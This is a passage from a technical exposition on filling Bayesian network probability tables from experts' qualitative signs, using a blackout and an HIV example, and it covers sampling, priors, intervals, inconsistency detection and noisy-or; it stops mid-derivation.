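The positive additive synergy eliminates the rule "with either fault" and leaves the other five. The centre of a four-dimensional region with five corners is the average of those corners. One of the five rules has a 1 for p(neither), two have a 1 for p(station), two for p(line) and four for p(both), so the centre is again 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. Each probability can still range from 0 to 1, because "never" and "always" satisfy every sign an expert could give and so remain corners of the region.

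### Drawing tables from the permitted region

Beyond a few causes, and especially with synergies, exact formulas are no longer available, and a program has to estimate averages from randomly drawn tables. The obvious method is to discard the tables that violate a sign. This works for the blackout, where one table in 48 is kept, but with four causes and influences alone it takes about 12.5 million draws to get each usable table. Druzdzel and van der Gaag, who sampled this way in 1995, suggested first computing bounds on each unknown and then drawing only within them. That helps once the expert has given some numbers, but with signs alone the bounds on each table entry are 0 and 1, so the program would discard as many tables as before.

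If the only statements are influences, a program can sample tables without discarding any, because under the uniform starting assumption the order of the entries is independent of the sorted values. For the blackout, the program draws four random numbers, sorts them, gives the lowest to p(neither) and the highest to p(both), and tosses a coin to assign the other two. For a larger table, it must choose among the permitted orders with equal probability.

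A standard way to draw a random permitted order is to shuffle. The program starts from any permitted order and repeatedly picks two neighbouring entries, swapping them with probability one half unless a sign fixes their order. After enough steps the order is almost uniformly random. *Generating uniform linear extensions using few random bits* (Huber, 2025) gives a version that makes it exactly uniform. This version runs a companion process that tracks how high each entry could be, and stops when only one order remains possible, whatever the starting order was. For n entries it needs at most 2.75 · n³ · ln(n) operations on average, or about 31,000 for the 16 entries of a table with four causes.

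Wang (2026), in *Optimal mixing of random-to-random shuffling on linear extensions*, proved that a different shuffle is faster. It picks two positions at random and moves the entry at one towards the other, swapping it with one neighbour at a time. If a sign rules out a swap, the entry stops and the neighbour that blocked it continues the move. The shuffle's work grows roughly with the square of the number of entries instead of the cube.

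An additive synergy compares sums, so the order of the entries is not enough to tell whether a table satisfies it. In this case, a program can use a sampler that moves from table to table within the permitted region. *Hit-and-run* starts from a permitted table, picks a random direction, finds the two points where the line in that direction leaves the region, and jumps to a random point between them. Another sampler, the ball walk, proposes a point within a fixed distance and stays put if that point lies outside the region. The ball walk depends on a good choice of distance, while hit-and-run needs none and can make long moves even from a narrow corner. According to *Hit-and-Run Mixes as Fast as the Ball Walk* (Zhang, 2026), the number of steps hit-and-run needs grows roughly with the square of the number of unknowns. This result assumes a convex region about equally wide in all directions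 and a starting distribution that is already spread out. A region defined by signs is long and thin, so a program should rescale it first.

Heck and Davis-Stober's sampler is a relative of hit-and-run that changes one entry at a time. Suppose the current blackout table is 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7, and the program is redrawing p(station). The influences limit it to between 0.1 and 0.7, and the additive synergy lowers the upper limit to 0.7 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.5. The program draws a number between 0.1 and 0.5 and moves on to the next entry. The method is designed for linear inequalities, but the same step can handle the product synergy here because p(station) occurs only once in that inequality. The product synergy raises the lower limit to 0.7 × 0.1 / 0.3 ≈ 0.23.

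Adding product synergy makes the region non-convex, so the known limits on the number of sampling steps no longer apply. The tables for "always" and "only with both faults" each satisfy the negative product synergy for a blackout, but their average (0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1) violates it. Anyone who samples from such a region should compare several runs from different starting tables.

These samplers also yield volumes that are too small to estimate directly. Heck and Davis-Stober add the inequalities in stages, estimate the share of tables that survives each stage, and multiply the shares. In the blackout example, p(neither) is the lowest entry in 1/4 of all tables, and p(both) is the highest in 1/3 of those. The additive synergy and the product synergy for a blackout then each keep 1/2 of the remaining tables, which leaves 1/48 of all tables. Each of these fractions takes far fewer samples to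 estimate than a share like 1 in 12.5 million.

### What the expected values owe to the starting assumption

The expected values matter because, as Druzdzel and van der Gaag note, a decision-maker needs only the expected value of an uncertain probability. *Systematic Search for Recipes to Generate Induced Pluripotent Stem Cells* applies a similar idea to networks that describe change over time. Its method averages a network's predictions over all the probability tables that fit the qualitative knowledge, and can do so without measurements. The average depends on the weight given to each table, which can't be determined from signs.

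Treating all tables as equally likely is only one way to be neutral. Druzdzel and van der Gaag treated all *joint distributions* as equally likely. If the model contains only the two faults and the blackout, both approaches give the same distribution over the blackout's table. If we add the town's trams to the model without imposing the independences in its graph, each of the four blackout probabilities instead starts with a Beta(2,2) distribution, which peaks at 0.5 and makes values near 0 and 1 unlikely. Two plus signs then give expected values of 0.27, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.73. The extra variable has changed these values even though the engineer has said nothing new about blackouts.

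Assuming that blackouts are rare changes much more. Suppose each of the four probabilities starts with a Beta(1,9) distribution, with mean 0.1. In Feelders and van der Gaag's interpretation, this is equivalent to having seen eight nights of each kind without a blackout.

| Starting assumption for each entry | p(neither) | p(station) | p(line) | p(both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
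| Beta(2,2), peak at 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Beta(1,9), average 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The signs keep 1/12 of the probability in every row, because four independent draws from the same distribution are equally likely to come in any order. The expected values also have the same order in every row, but their sizes depend almost entirely on the starting assumption.

Under the uniform assumption, each additional cause with a plus sign also lowers the expected probability of a blackout on a night without any fault, although the engineer never commented on such nights. With two, three, four and five causes, this probability is the lowest of 4, 8, 16 and 32 random numbers between 0 and 1, which averages 1/5, 1/9, 1/17 and 1/33.

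Suppose the station fails on one night in 1,000 and the line breaks on one in 100. The town would then lose power on about one night in five with the values in the first row, and on about one in 36 with those in the last row. Any engineer could say which is closer to the truth. Signs alone can't distinguish between the two rows, however many the expert gives, but a single figure for how often the town loses power on ordinary nights would be enough.

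## Adding ranges, comparisons and a few numbers

The engineer's signs are consistent with blackout probabilities at any level, since a table with four equal entries satisfies them all. Numerical estimates for some entries set the level, and the signs then limit the entries that nobody has estimated. Suppose the engineer thinks the town loses power on 10 of every 100 nights with no fault and on 70 of every 100 nights with both faults, so that p(neither) = 0.1 and p(both) = 0.7.

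### Three figures and a comparison

Both influences are positive, so p(station) and p(line) must each lie between 0.1 and 0.7. If every pair of values in that range is equally likely, each probability has an expected value of 0.4.

The positive additive synergy requires p(station) + p(line) to be at most 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. The remaining pairs form a triangle with corners at (0.1, 0.1), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.7). Its centre is the average of the corners, so both expected values fall to 0.3. Each probability can still range from 0.1 to 0.7.

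The negative product synergy for a blackout requires p(station) · p(line) to be at least 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. This constraint removes the pairs in which both values are small and raises each expected value to 0.35.

Suppose the engineer adds that a failed station is worse than a broken line. Then p(line) can't exceed 0.4, because it is the smaller of two probabilities that sum to at most 0.8. If the engineer then estimates p(station) at 0.5, the additive synergy limits p(line) to 0.3. The influences alone give p(line) a lower bound of 0.1, but the product synergy raises that bound to 0.07 / 0.5 = 0.14.

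| Answers so far | p(station): range | expected | p(line): range | expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both influences +, p(neither) = 0.1, p(both) = 0.7 | 0.10–0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10–0.70 | 0.40 |
| Additive synergy + | 0.10–0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10–0.70 | 0.30 |
| Product synergy, blackout − | 0.10–0.70 | 0.35 | 0.10–0.70 | 0.35 |
| Station worse than line | 0.26–0.70 | 0.46 | 0.10–0.40 | 0.24 |
| p(station) = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.14–0.30 | 0.22 |

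### Which numbers to ask for first

The entry for no faults is a lower limit for every other entry, and the entry for all faults is an upper limit. With five causes, two answers bound the other 30 entries. Answers of 0.01 and 0.3 leave each of those entries a range of 0.29, while 0.02 and 0.95 leave a range of 0.93. In a table as small as the blackout's, it matters little which two entries the expert estimates. Estimates of 0.5 and 0.3 for the two single faults would have left p(neither) between 0 and 0.3 and p(both) between 0.5 and 1. These ranges are no worse than those left by estimating p(neither) and p(both).

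The stronger reason to start with p(neither) is that it applies to nearly every night. If the station fails on one night in 1,000 and the line breaks on one in 100, about 99% of nights have no fault. The engineer also may not have to supply p(neither). If one night in ten is dark in the utility's logs, that share and the two positive influences already imply that p(neither) is between 0.09 and 0.10. By contrast, varying p(line) within its remaining range changes the share of dark nights by less than 0.002.

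The figure for both faults is harder to estimate. At those rates they coincide on one night in 100,000, or about once in 270 years, so the engineer has to judge a situation that nobody at the utility has seen. An error in p(both) spreads to every entry it limits. Recording a range is safer. If the engineer says p(both) is between 0.6 and 0.9, p(line) lies between 0.12 and 0.50 instead of between 0.14 and 0.30.

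The interviewer can then ask about whichever entry still has the widest range. *Computing Probability Intervals Under Independency Constraints* (van der Gaag, 1991) proposes building up a network's numbers this way, using the computed intervals to guide the expert's next answers.

Some methods for filling in large tables also begin with the two extremes. InterBeta asks the expert for the effect's distribution when all parents are in their best state and when all are in their worst, fits a beta distribution to each, and interpolates the rest of the table. *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Blomaard, Nane and Hanea, 2025) compared InterBeta with two other methods. The tests used simulated tables and tables that experts had filled in completely, for networks about pollinating insects, food security and polar bears. A version of InterBeta that gives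 each parent its own weight did best. But an optimisation program chose the inputs that best reproduced each known table, so the comparison shows how closely the methods can fit a table with better inputs than experts might supply.

Interpolation replaces the range given by the signs with a single value, but it needs an extra assumption. The simplest version places p(station) and p(line) between 0.1 and 0.7 in proportion to two weights that add up to 1. Whatever the weights are, the two probabilities sum to 0.8, so the additive synergy is zero. An engineer who believes the synergy is clearly positive could not accept the resulting table.

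The choice of formula can change a network's output considerably. *Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support* applied two formulas to the same graphs, each with its own set of expert answers. With both formulas, the options the organisation had chosen ranked near the top. But the probabilities differed, with a median total variation distance of 0.30 in one network and 0.34 in the other. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

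### One unknown for every possible case

Many useful facts are not about a single table entry, such as a log of dark nights or the share of blackouts that happen with a failed station. Druzdzel and van der Gaag's 1995 method puts these facts and the signs into the same form.

The method starts from the joint distribution. The HIV network has four yes/no variables: needle sharing, sexual intercourse, condom use and infection. Condom use depends on intercourse, and infection depends on the other three. There are 16 possible combinations of values, and the method treats the probability of each one as an unknown, x1 to x16. The unknowns can't be negative and must sum to 1.

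The next step is to translate every statement into an equation or inequality in these unknowns. Any unconditional probability is a sum of some of them. For example, the probability of infection is the sum of the eight unknowns for combinations that include infection, so a prevalence of 0.005 becomes one equation. A conditional probability is a ratio of two sums, so "Between 10% and 25% of infected people share needles" becomes two inequalities. Together they put the probability of being infected and sharing needles between 0.1 and 0.25 times the probability of being infected.

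A sign compares two ratios. Consider only people who have intercourse and use condoms, who fall into four groups:

| | Infected | Not infected |
|---|---|---|
| **Share needles** | x1 | x2 |
| **Do not share needles** | x3 | x6 |

The probability of infection is x1/(x1 + x2) for those who share needles and x3/(x3 + x6) for those who don't. A positive influence means that the first is at least as large as the second. Multiplying out gives x1·x3 + x1·x6 ≥ x1·x3 + x2·x3, and the common term cancels:

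x1 · x6 − x2 · x3 ≥ 0

Druzdzel and van der Gaag print the two products the other way round, which must be a slip because it would make needle sharing protect against infection. The other three inequalities for this influence have the same form.

A program then draws joint distributions at random, treating all of them as equally likely, and keeps those that satisfy every statement. A simple way to draw one is to generate 16 independent random numbers from an exponential distribution and divide each by their total, as *Distributional statistics of nonequilibrium* (2026) describes. For each distribution it keeps, the program calculates the probabilities that the network needs. A histogram of the results for one table entry approximates a *second-order distribution*, a probability distribution over the unknown value of a probability. The average of this distribution is the expected value that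 a decision-maker would use.

### What the demonstration found

Druzdzel and van der Gaag tried this with four statements:

- Everyone who uses a condom has intercourse.
- Intercourse is more common than needle sharing.
- Infection is more probable among people who share needles than among people who have intercourse.
- Needle sharing causes between 10% and 25% of infections.

They collected 10,000 matching distributions and plotted histograms for the probability of intercourse and the probability of infection for someone who shares needles and has intercourse without a condom. None of the statements mentions either probability directly. The second still ranged from 0 to 1, which they took as an argument for histograms, since the interval alone would be useless.

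None of the four statements is a qualitative influence or a synergy, although the paper explains how to translate both, so the demonstration doesn't show how much signs contribute. Adding signs would not have closed the interval, because they set no bounds by themselves.

The fourth statement is also easy to mistranslate. Druzdzel and van der Gaag wrote it as a limit on the proportion of infected people who share needles. But some infected people who share needles caught the virus through intercourse, so the proportion who share needles is at least as large as the proportion infected by needles. Only the lower limit of 10% still holds.

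The starting assumption matters even more. Half of all combinations include infection, and the four statements hardly limit how common infection is, so its average probability in the matching distributions should be about 0.5. That is a hundred times the prevalence of 0.005 that the paper quotes from morbidity tables. The paper uses the 0.005 figure to illustrate the translation but leaves it out of the demonstration.

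### Equations that random draws never satisfy

Adding the prevalence would have stopped the procedure, because a random draw has zero probability of satisfying an exact equation. Relaxing the equation to a range hardly helps, because with 16 unknowns only about one draw in 100 trillion has a prevalence between 0.004 and 0.006.

Some equations are easy to build into the draws. For the prevalence, the program can draw the eight unknowns for infected people and the eight for uninfected people separately, then scale the first group to sum to 0.005 and the second to 0.995. For the statement about condoms, it can set the four unknowns for condom use without intercourse to zero and draw the other twelve.

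Independences are harder. The graph implies that needle sharing is independent of intercourse and condom use, which means equations between products of sums, and no simple scaling satisfies them. Drawing the entries of the network's tables avoids the problem, because multiplying the tables together always produces a joint distribution with the right independences. For the HIV network this takes 12 numbers instead of 16. But statements that are simple in one set of unknowns can be complicated in the other:

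| Statement | In table entries | In joint unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing needles makes infection more likely | Linear | Products of two unknowns |
| Condoms weaken the effect of intercourse (negative additive synergy) | Linear | Ten terms, each a product of four unknowns |
| 0.5% of people are infected | Eight products of four entries each | Linear |
| 10% to 25% of infected people share needles | Products of entries | Linear |
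| Needle sharing is independent of intercourse and condom use | Always true | Equations between products |

Table entries are the better choice of unknowns when the expert mostly gives signs, and joint probabilities are better when the expert mostly quotes population statistics. When the parents' probabilities are known, as the faults' are in the blackout example, an overall frequency is also linear in the entries of the effect's table, so table entries can handle both kinds of statement.

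Another way to avoid exact equations is to allow for error in the expert's numbers. In *Second Order Probabilities for Uncertain and Conflicting Evidence*, Paaß treats eliciting a probability as a measurement that random noise may disturb. The program starts with a sample that approximately represents the probabilities and keeps modifying it with the Metropolis algorithm, which proposes small random changes and accepts or rejects each one. The successive samples then follow the desired second-order distribution. A stated prevalence of 0.005 pulls the samples towards that value without requiring any of them to match it.

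### Bounds first, then draws

Before drawing any samples, Druzdzel and van der Gaag bound each unknown using linear programming, a standard method for maximising or minimising a linear expression under linear constraints. They find the smallest and largest values each unknown can take while satisfying all the linear equations and inequalities. For example, if at most 25% of infected people share needles, no unknown for an infected person who shares needles can exceed 0.25.

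These limits never exclude the true distribution, but they use only the linear statements. Influences and synergies are not linear when the unknowns are joint probabilities, so the preliminary step leaves out the statements that experts find easiest to make.

A conditional probability is a ratio of two sums, but linear programming can also bound it. *Constraint Propagation with Imprecise Conditional Probabilities* rescales the unknowns so that the denominator equals 1, which leaves only the numerator to maximise or minimise.

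The number of unknowns doubles with each additional yes/no variable, so the method also divides the network into overlapping groups. It links the parents of each variable to each other, ignores the directions of the arrows, and adds links until every loop of four or more variables has a link between two that are not neighbours in the loop. Each group is then a *clique*, a set of variables that are all linked to one another and to which no other variable can be added. The storm network has three cliques: storm, line and station; line, station and blackout; blackout and trams. They need 8 + 8 + 4 = 20 unknowns instead of 32.

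Van der Gaag showed in 1991 that neighbouring cliques need only agree on the probabilities of the variables they share. Here the first two cliques must give the same probability for each combination of line and station, and the last two must give the same probability of a blackout. These conditions are linear and account for every independence between cliques. Each statement must concern variables within one clique, and the computation stays manageable only if the largest clique is small. Van der Gaag conceded that the resulting intervals may be too wide for practical use, but called them "honest" because they reflect the information that nobody has supplied.

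Druzdzel and van der Gaag's second reason for the split was that experts usually describe short chains of causes and feel uncomfortable with more global questions. A variable and its parents always fall within one clique, so the split never divides a causal mechanism.

Splitting the network into cliques doesn't help with the HIV example. Infection has the other three variables as parents, so all four form a single clique with the original 16 unknowns. Needle sharing is independent of the other two parents, but the linear conditions can't express this because all three are in the same clique. They can't express the independence of the two faults in the blackout network for the same reason.

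### What equally likely distributions assume

Treating all joint distributions as equally likely sounds neutral, but it is a strong assumption about each variable. The uniform distribution over joint distributions is a Dirichlet distribution with all its parameters equal to 1. *Scaling of Model Approximation Errors and Expected Entropy Distances* (2012) states the property that matters here: when outcomes are grouped, their parameters add up. A yes/no variable in a network of n such variables is "yes" in half of the 2^n outcomes, so its probability follows a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 2^(n−1). The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is

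1 / (2 · √(2^n + 1))

The standard deviation of the prevalence is 0.12 for four variables and 0.016 for ten. In a network of ten variables, a prevalence of 0.005 would be more than 30 standard deviations from the average. This concentration around the average comes from the number of variables, so adding even irrelevant ones increases it.

Table entries concentrate in the same way, as they did when we added the trams to the model. With ten variables instead of four, each of the four blackout probabilities starts with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.03. Two positive influences then move the expected values only to about 0.47, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.53.

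*Condensation Transition in Entropy-Constrained Probability Spaces* (2026) describes the general tendency of uniform draws to favour high-entropy distributions, which spread probability evenly. It replaces the uniform assumption with one that makes such distributions exponentially less likely, but loses the convenient formulas. Someone building a network can more simply draw each table separately, so that the entries don't depend on how many other variables the model has. This still assumes that each entry is uniform, which is a poor assumption for rare events, but one or two numbers from the expert will correct most of the error.

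### When the answers contradict each other

Some table always satisfies a set of signs, but there may be none once numbers are added. Suppose the engineer keeps the positive additive synergy and the estimates 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7, then puts p(line) at 0.4. The synergy requires 0.7 + 0.1 to be at least 0.5 + 0.4, but the sums are 0.8 and 0.9. The *feasible set*, all the tables that satisfy every statement so far, is now empty.

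Minimum strengths can have the same effect. If the engineer calls both influences strong, with a cut-off of 0.30, and gives 0.1 and 0.7 for the extremes, each single fault must bring the probability to at least 0.4. The synergy limits the sum of these two probabilities to at most 0.8, so the only feasible table is 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7. At a cut-off of 0.35, no table is feasible. Having only one feasible table is also a reason to go back to the engineer, because calling an influence strong isn't meant to be that precise.

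Statements in different cliques can also contradict each other. Suppose the engineer says, while discussing storms, that the line breaks on one night in 100. Later, while discussing blackouts, the engineer says that the town is dark on one night in ten and that the line is down on 30% of those nights. The line would then be down on at least three nights in 100. Each clique is consistent by itself, so the contradiction appears only when the two cliques have to agree on how often the line is down.

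For linear statements, a linear program shows whether the feasible set is empty. Detecting inconsistencies is not straightforward with product synergies, or with influences written in joint unknowns, although Druzdzel and van der Gaag call it "quite straightforward". Chinneck (2007), in *Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization*, points out that a nonlinear solver can prove that a solution exists by finding one, but its failure to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Likewise, a million random draws without a match may mean that the statements conflict, or only that the feasible set is tiny, as it is with a realistic prevalence. This is another reason to write signs in terms of table entries.

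### Finding the statement to revisit

An empty feasible set means that the statements can't all hold, but it doesn't identify which ones conflict. The interviewer needs a small group of conflicting statements, so that the engineer can reconsider those and leave the others alone. Optimisation researchers call a conflicting group an *irreducible infeasible subset* if removing any one statement makes the rest of the group compatible.

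Chinneck describes a simple way to find one, the deletion filter. The program drops each statement in turn and tests the remainder. If the remainder is still contradictory, the dropped statement wasn't needed for the conflict and stays out. Otherwise the program puts it back. For the engineer's seven linear statements, the filter runs as follows:

| Statement dropped | Can the rest all hold? | Outcome |
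|---|---|---|
| p(neither) = 0.1 | Yes, with p(neither) = 0.2 | Put back |
| Influence of the station + | No | Leave out |
| Influence of the line + | No | Leave out |
| Additive synergy + | Yes | Put back |
| p(station) = 0.5 | Yes, with p(station) = 0.4 | Put back |
| p(line) = 0.4 | Yes, with p(line) = 0.3 | Put back |
| p(both) = 0.7 | Yes, with p(both) = 0.8 | Put back |

The other five statements together produce the conflict, and the two influences play no part in it. The filter finds only one such group at a time, so the program has to test the whole set again after each repair. Current optimisation software can find these groups automatically. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes a new tool that does this, and notes that a problem may contain many conflicting groups and that the tool may not return the smallest. An engineer would want the smallest, since even five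 statements are a lot to weigh against each other. *Lower Bounds for Minimum-Cardinality Infeasible Subsystems in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2026) develops a way to prove that no smaller group exists.

Changing any one of the four numbers by 0.1 would resolve the conflict, and so would withdrawing the synergy. Druzdzel and van der Gaag planned to rank an expert's statements by how robust each is likely to be and suggest revising the least robust. They expected qualitative statements to be more reliable than numbers. The swine fever meetings give this some support, but only for the order of probabilities. An additive synergy is harder to judge than an order, so its sign should not automatically be trusted over a number. Here p(both) is probably the least reliable of the five statements, because the engineer has never seen a night with both.

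The interviewer can also give the ranking to a program. Chinneck's elastic filter lets each constraint stretch and looks for the solution with the least total stretching, and weights can protect the constraints that people trust. If p(both) has the lowest weight, the program moves it from 0.7 to 0.8 and changes nothing else. The interviewer should present this change as a question: "If one fault alone causes a blackout on 50 nights in 100 and the other alone on 40, and the two together do more than the sum of their separate effects, then both should cause one on at least 80. You said 70. Which of these would you change?"

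Asking cannot always resolve a conflict, for example when two experts disagree about a sign and neither will change their mind. Paaß's method combines conflicting probabilities according to their reliability. *Modeling semantics of inconsistent qualitative knowledge* does something similar for qualitative statements. It assigns each incompatible view its own class of networks, gives the classes different degrees of belief, and averages the predictions of networks sampled from them. The paper tests this approach on ASIA, a standard example network, and on a model of how breast cancer spreads to bone. Averaging lets the work continue, but if one expert says a cause raises a risk and the other says it lowers the risk, the average may show almost no effect, which neither expert believes.

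## Choosing one set of numbers, or keeping the ranges

An expert's answers in an interview usually don't fix every number. In the blackout example, the engineer has put p(neither) at 0.1, p(station) at 0.5 and p(both) at 0.7, and the signs allow any p(line) from 0.14 to 0.30. If the utility has no records of nights with only a broken line, the network builder can pick one value from that range, reason with the whole range, or fill the table with a formula that needs fewer numbers.

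### Picking one table

The most natural choice is the average of all feasible tables. If every value from 0.14 to 0.30 is equally likely, the average puts p(line) at 0.22. For a question about a single night, the average tables give the same answer as averaging over all the tables, because the probability of any full state is a product of one entry from each table. This requires the uncertainty about each table to be independent of the uncertainty about the others. The average also satisfies every influence and additive synergy, since those inequalities are linear. Product synergies are not linear, so a program has to check them separately. The weakness is the assumption that all tables are equally likely, which matters most when the expert has given only signs.

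Another approach is to choose the table with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the statements allow, so as to add nothing to what the expert said. A yes/no probability has its highest entropy at 0.5, so p(line) becomes 0.30, the closest allowed value. But p(station) and p(line) then sum to 0.8, as do p(neither) and p(both), so the additive synergy is zero, although the engineer said it was positive. With signs alone the result is worse, because all four entries become 0.5 and neither fault affects the town's power.

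The highest-entropy table can also depend on how often the faults occur, which should have no bearing on their effects. Suppose the engineer hasn't yet estimated p(station). Weighting the four situations equally gives 0.40 for both p(station) and p(line). Maximizing the entropy of the joint distribution instead weights each situation by its probability. If the line breaks on one night in 100 and the station fails on one in 1,000, this gives 0.48 for p(line) and 0.32 for p(station). The line looks like the more dangerous fault only because it breaks more often.

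*Belief Updating and Learning in Semi-Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (de Campos and Cozman, 2005) mentions a third rule, which picks the estimate whose worst possible loss is smallest, but does not pursue it because the computation is demanding. For a single range and squared error, this estimate is the midpoint, which for p(line) happens to equal the average. The table compares the rules at three stages of the interview. Each cell lists p(neither), p(station), p(line) and p(both) in that order, and the entropy column weights the four situations equally.

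| Engineer's answers | Average | Highest entropy | Midpoint of each range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs only | 0.13, 0.40, 0.40, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| Signs, p(neither), p(both) | 0.10, 0.35, 0.35, 0.70 | 0.10, 0.40, 0.40, 0.70 | 0.10, 0.40, 0.40, 0.70 |
| Signs and three numbers | 0.10, 0.50, 0.22, 0.70 | 0.10, 0.50, 0.30, 0.70 | 0.10, 0.50, 0.22, 0.70 |

Of the three, only the average keeps any effect of the faults when the expert has given nothing but signs.

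The builder can also show the engineer one of these tables and let them adjust it, while a program displays the range that the other answers leave for each entry. Suppose the engineer sees 0.22 and changes it to 0.20, which gives the table 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7. This assumes that the engineer can judge numbers, at least when correcting a proposal. Because of anchoring, an engineer who first sees 0.30 may well stop at 0.27. Starting two experts from opposite ends of the range would show how much the starting point matters.

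How much the choice matters depends on the question. It hardly affects the share of dark nights. But suppose the town is dark and a dispatcher wants to know whether the line is down. At the fault rates above, the probability is 0.014 if p(line) is 0.14, and 0.029 if p(line) is 0.30. With a single table, the reader would see only one of these values and not the twofold difference between them.

### Intervals in a half-finished network

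*From Qualitative to Quantitative Probabilistic Networks* (Renooij and van der Gaag, 2002) combines signs and numbers in a *semi-qualitative* network, where each variable has either a complete numerical table or a sign on every incoming arrow. The builder starts with signs everywhere, replaces them with numbers for a few variables at a time, and checks the network's inferences after each step.

To reason with signs and numbers together, they give every arrow an interval that contains the change the cause makes to the probability of the effect, for every combination of the other parents' values. A plus sign becomes [0, 1], a minus sign [−1, 0], a zero [0, 0] and a question mark [−1, 1]. If a variable has a numerical table, a program computes the smallest and largest differences from it. The same calculation works when one entry has only a range. With p(line) between 0.14 and 0.30, a failed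 station raises the probability of a blackout by 0.40 when the line is intact, and by between 0.40 and 0.56 when it is broken. The station's interval is therefore [0.40, 0.56], and the line's is [0.04, 0.20].

The algorithm then works like sign propagation, but it multiplies intervals along a chain and adds them across parallel paths. Suppose the engineer has given only a plus for the storm's influence on each fault. The path through the line contributes [0, 1] × [0.04, 0.20] = [0, 0.20], and the path through the station contributes [0, 0.56], for a total of [0, 0.76]. This interval contains the true effect but is too wide, because a storm can't raise the probability of a blackout by more than p(both) − p(neither) = 0.6. The intervals record only differences, and the algorithm adds the largest difference for each arrow even though no single table contains both.

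Reasoning against an arrow needs its own interval, because the strength of an influence is not symmetric. Renooij and van der Gaag start with the widest interval of the right sign, [0, 1] or [−1, 0], and narrow it with Bayes' rule once both variables have numbers. They also propose an earlier shortcut for a variable with no parents, one child and a known probability x, which caps the reverse interval at the larger of x and 1 − x. The wider default is safer, because the intervals record the difference between the probabilities given the two possible observations, and that difference is 1 if the two variables always agree. The cap limits how far a single observation can move the probability away from x, which is a different quantity.

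Their worked example is an invented network of 14 variables, A to N, and shows how informative the answers can be. Observing B affects N along two paths with opposite effects, so signs alone give a question mark for N. They also give one for H and I. After the builder adds numbers for A, B, C, K, L, M and N, the path through L raises the probability of N by 0.20 to 0.40, and the path through M lowers it by 0.08 to 0.18. The sum is [0.02, 0.32], so the effect is positive. For H and I, whose tables still have no numbers, the interval is [−0.9, 0.9], which is nearly useless. All these figures compare B true with B false. Since B already had a probability of 0.22, learning that it is true changes the other probabilities by 0.78 times as much. (The paper prints 0.4 for the prior probability of A, but its later figures require 0.9.)

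Intervals take more computation than signs. A sign can change at most twice, while an interval can change every time the algorithm visits a variable, so in the worst case the running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. Renooij and van der Gaag propose limiting the number of changes. When a variable reaches the limit, the algorithm resets its interval to the widest one with the same sign. This keeps the running time polynomial, and the results are still correct but less informative.

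### Optimising over every allowed table

De Campos and Cozman avoid the loss of information by working directly with the tables. They treat every unknown probability as a variable in an optimisation problem, with the signs, synergies and any numbers as constraints. To find how an observation e affects a variable Q, a program minimises and maximises Pr(q | e) − Pr(q) over all the tables that satisfy the constraints. The effect is positive if the minimum is zero or more, and negative if the maximum is zero or less. If the minimum is below zero and the maximum above it, the statements do not determine the direction. In the storm example, this method would find the correct limit of 0.6 instead of 0.76.

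The drawback is that inference in the combined network is harder than in either kind alone. De Campos and Cozman proved it complete for the complexity class NP^PP. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. PP contains questions such as whether a probability in an ordinary Bayesian network exceeds one half. A problem in NP^PP requires finding a solution that can be checked only by answering a PP question. Here the solution is a set of tables, and checking it means running inference in the Bayesian network they define.

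Their proof starts from a known hard problem about a logical formula whose variables are split into two groups. The problem is to decide whether some setting of the first group makes the formula true for most settings of the second. They turn the formula into a network in which the first group's probabilities are free, each variable in the second group is a fair coin, and the remaining tables encode the logical operations. Choosing the best tables then means choosing a setting for the first group, and computing the probability means counting the settings of the second group that make the formula true. The construction barely uses the signs. The problem is hard because some probabilities are left open while others are fixed. Inference in credal networks, whose tables hold sets of probabilities, is equally hard in the worst case for the same reason.

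Typical networks may be easier to solve than the worst case. The formula for Pr(q | e) is a sum of very many products, so de Campos and Cozman follow the steps of an ordinary inference algorithm and store each intermediate result as a new unknown with a small constraint. In an example with six variables, this replaced 48 products of five or six unknowns with 36 products of two. Their solver then replaces each product with a new unknown, which leaves a linear program whose solution bounds the true answer. It splits the ranges of the unknowns until the bound is tight. The solver handled randomly generated networks with up to 150 variables and many qualitative relations. They warn that densely connected networks may still need approximate methods.

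They report much less about how wide the answers are. The one probability range in the paper, 0.21 to 0.32, comes from an example that also uses 40 data records. The blackout is small enough to calculate by hand, and it shows how the range for a broken line, given that the town is dark, narrows as the engineer adds numbers:

| Engineer's answers | Probability that the line is broken, given a blackout |
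|---|---|
| Signs only | 0.010 to 1 |
| Signs, p(neither) = 0.1, p(both) = 0.7 | 0.010 to 0.066 |
| Signs and three numbers | 0.014 to 0.029 |

With signs alone, we learn only that a blackout doesn't lower the probability of a broken line below its usual 0.01. Knowing two numbers removes most of the uncertainty, mainly because one of them is p(neither).

The builder can also use a range to decide when to stop questioning the engineer. If the utility sends a crew whenever the probability of a broken line exceeds 0.05, the range in the last row is already narrow enough to decide. If the threshold is 0.02, the range includes values on both sides of it, and the engineer should say more about p(line). With a single table, the builder would get a definite answer in both cases and wouldn't see that the second one needs more information.

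### What noisy-or assumes about synergy

Formulas that fill a table from a few numbers take the opposite approach and assume away the uncertainty. The noisy-or is the most widely used. Large medical systems rely on it, including QMR-DT, which covers about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings. Expressing it with a background cause shows what it implies for the blackout. Let n be p(neither), the probability that something other than the two faults causes a blackout. Let a be the probability that a failed station does not cause a blackout by itself, and b the same probability for a broken line. The town keeps its power only if every cause that is present fails to act:

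1 − p(station) = (1 − n) · a

1 − p(line) = (1 − n) · b

1 − p(both) = (1 − n) · a · b

Substituting these into the definition of additive synergy gives

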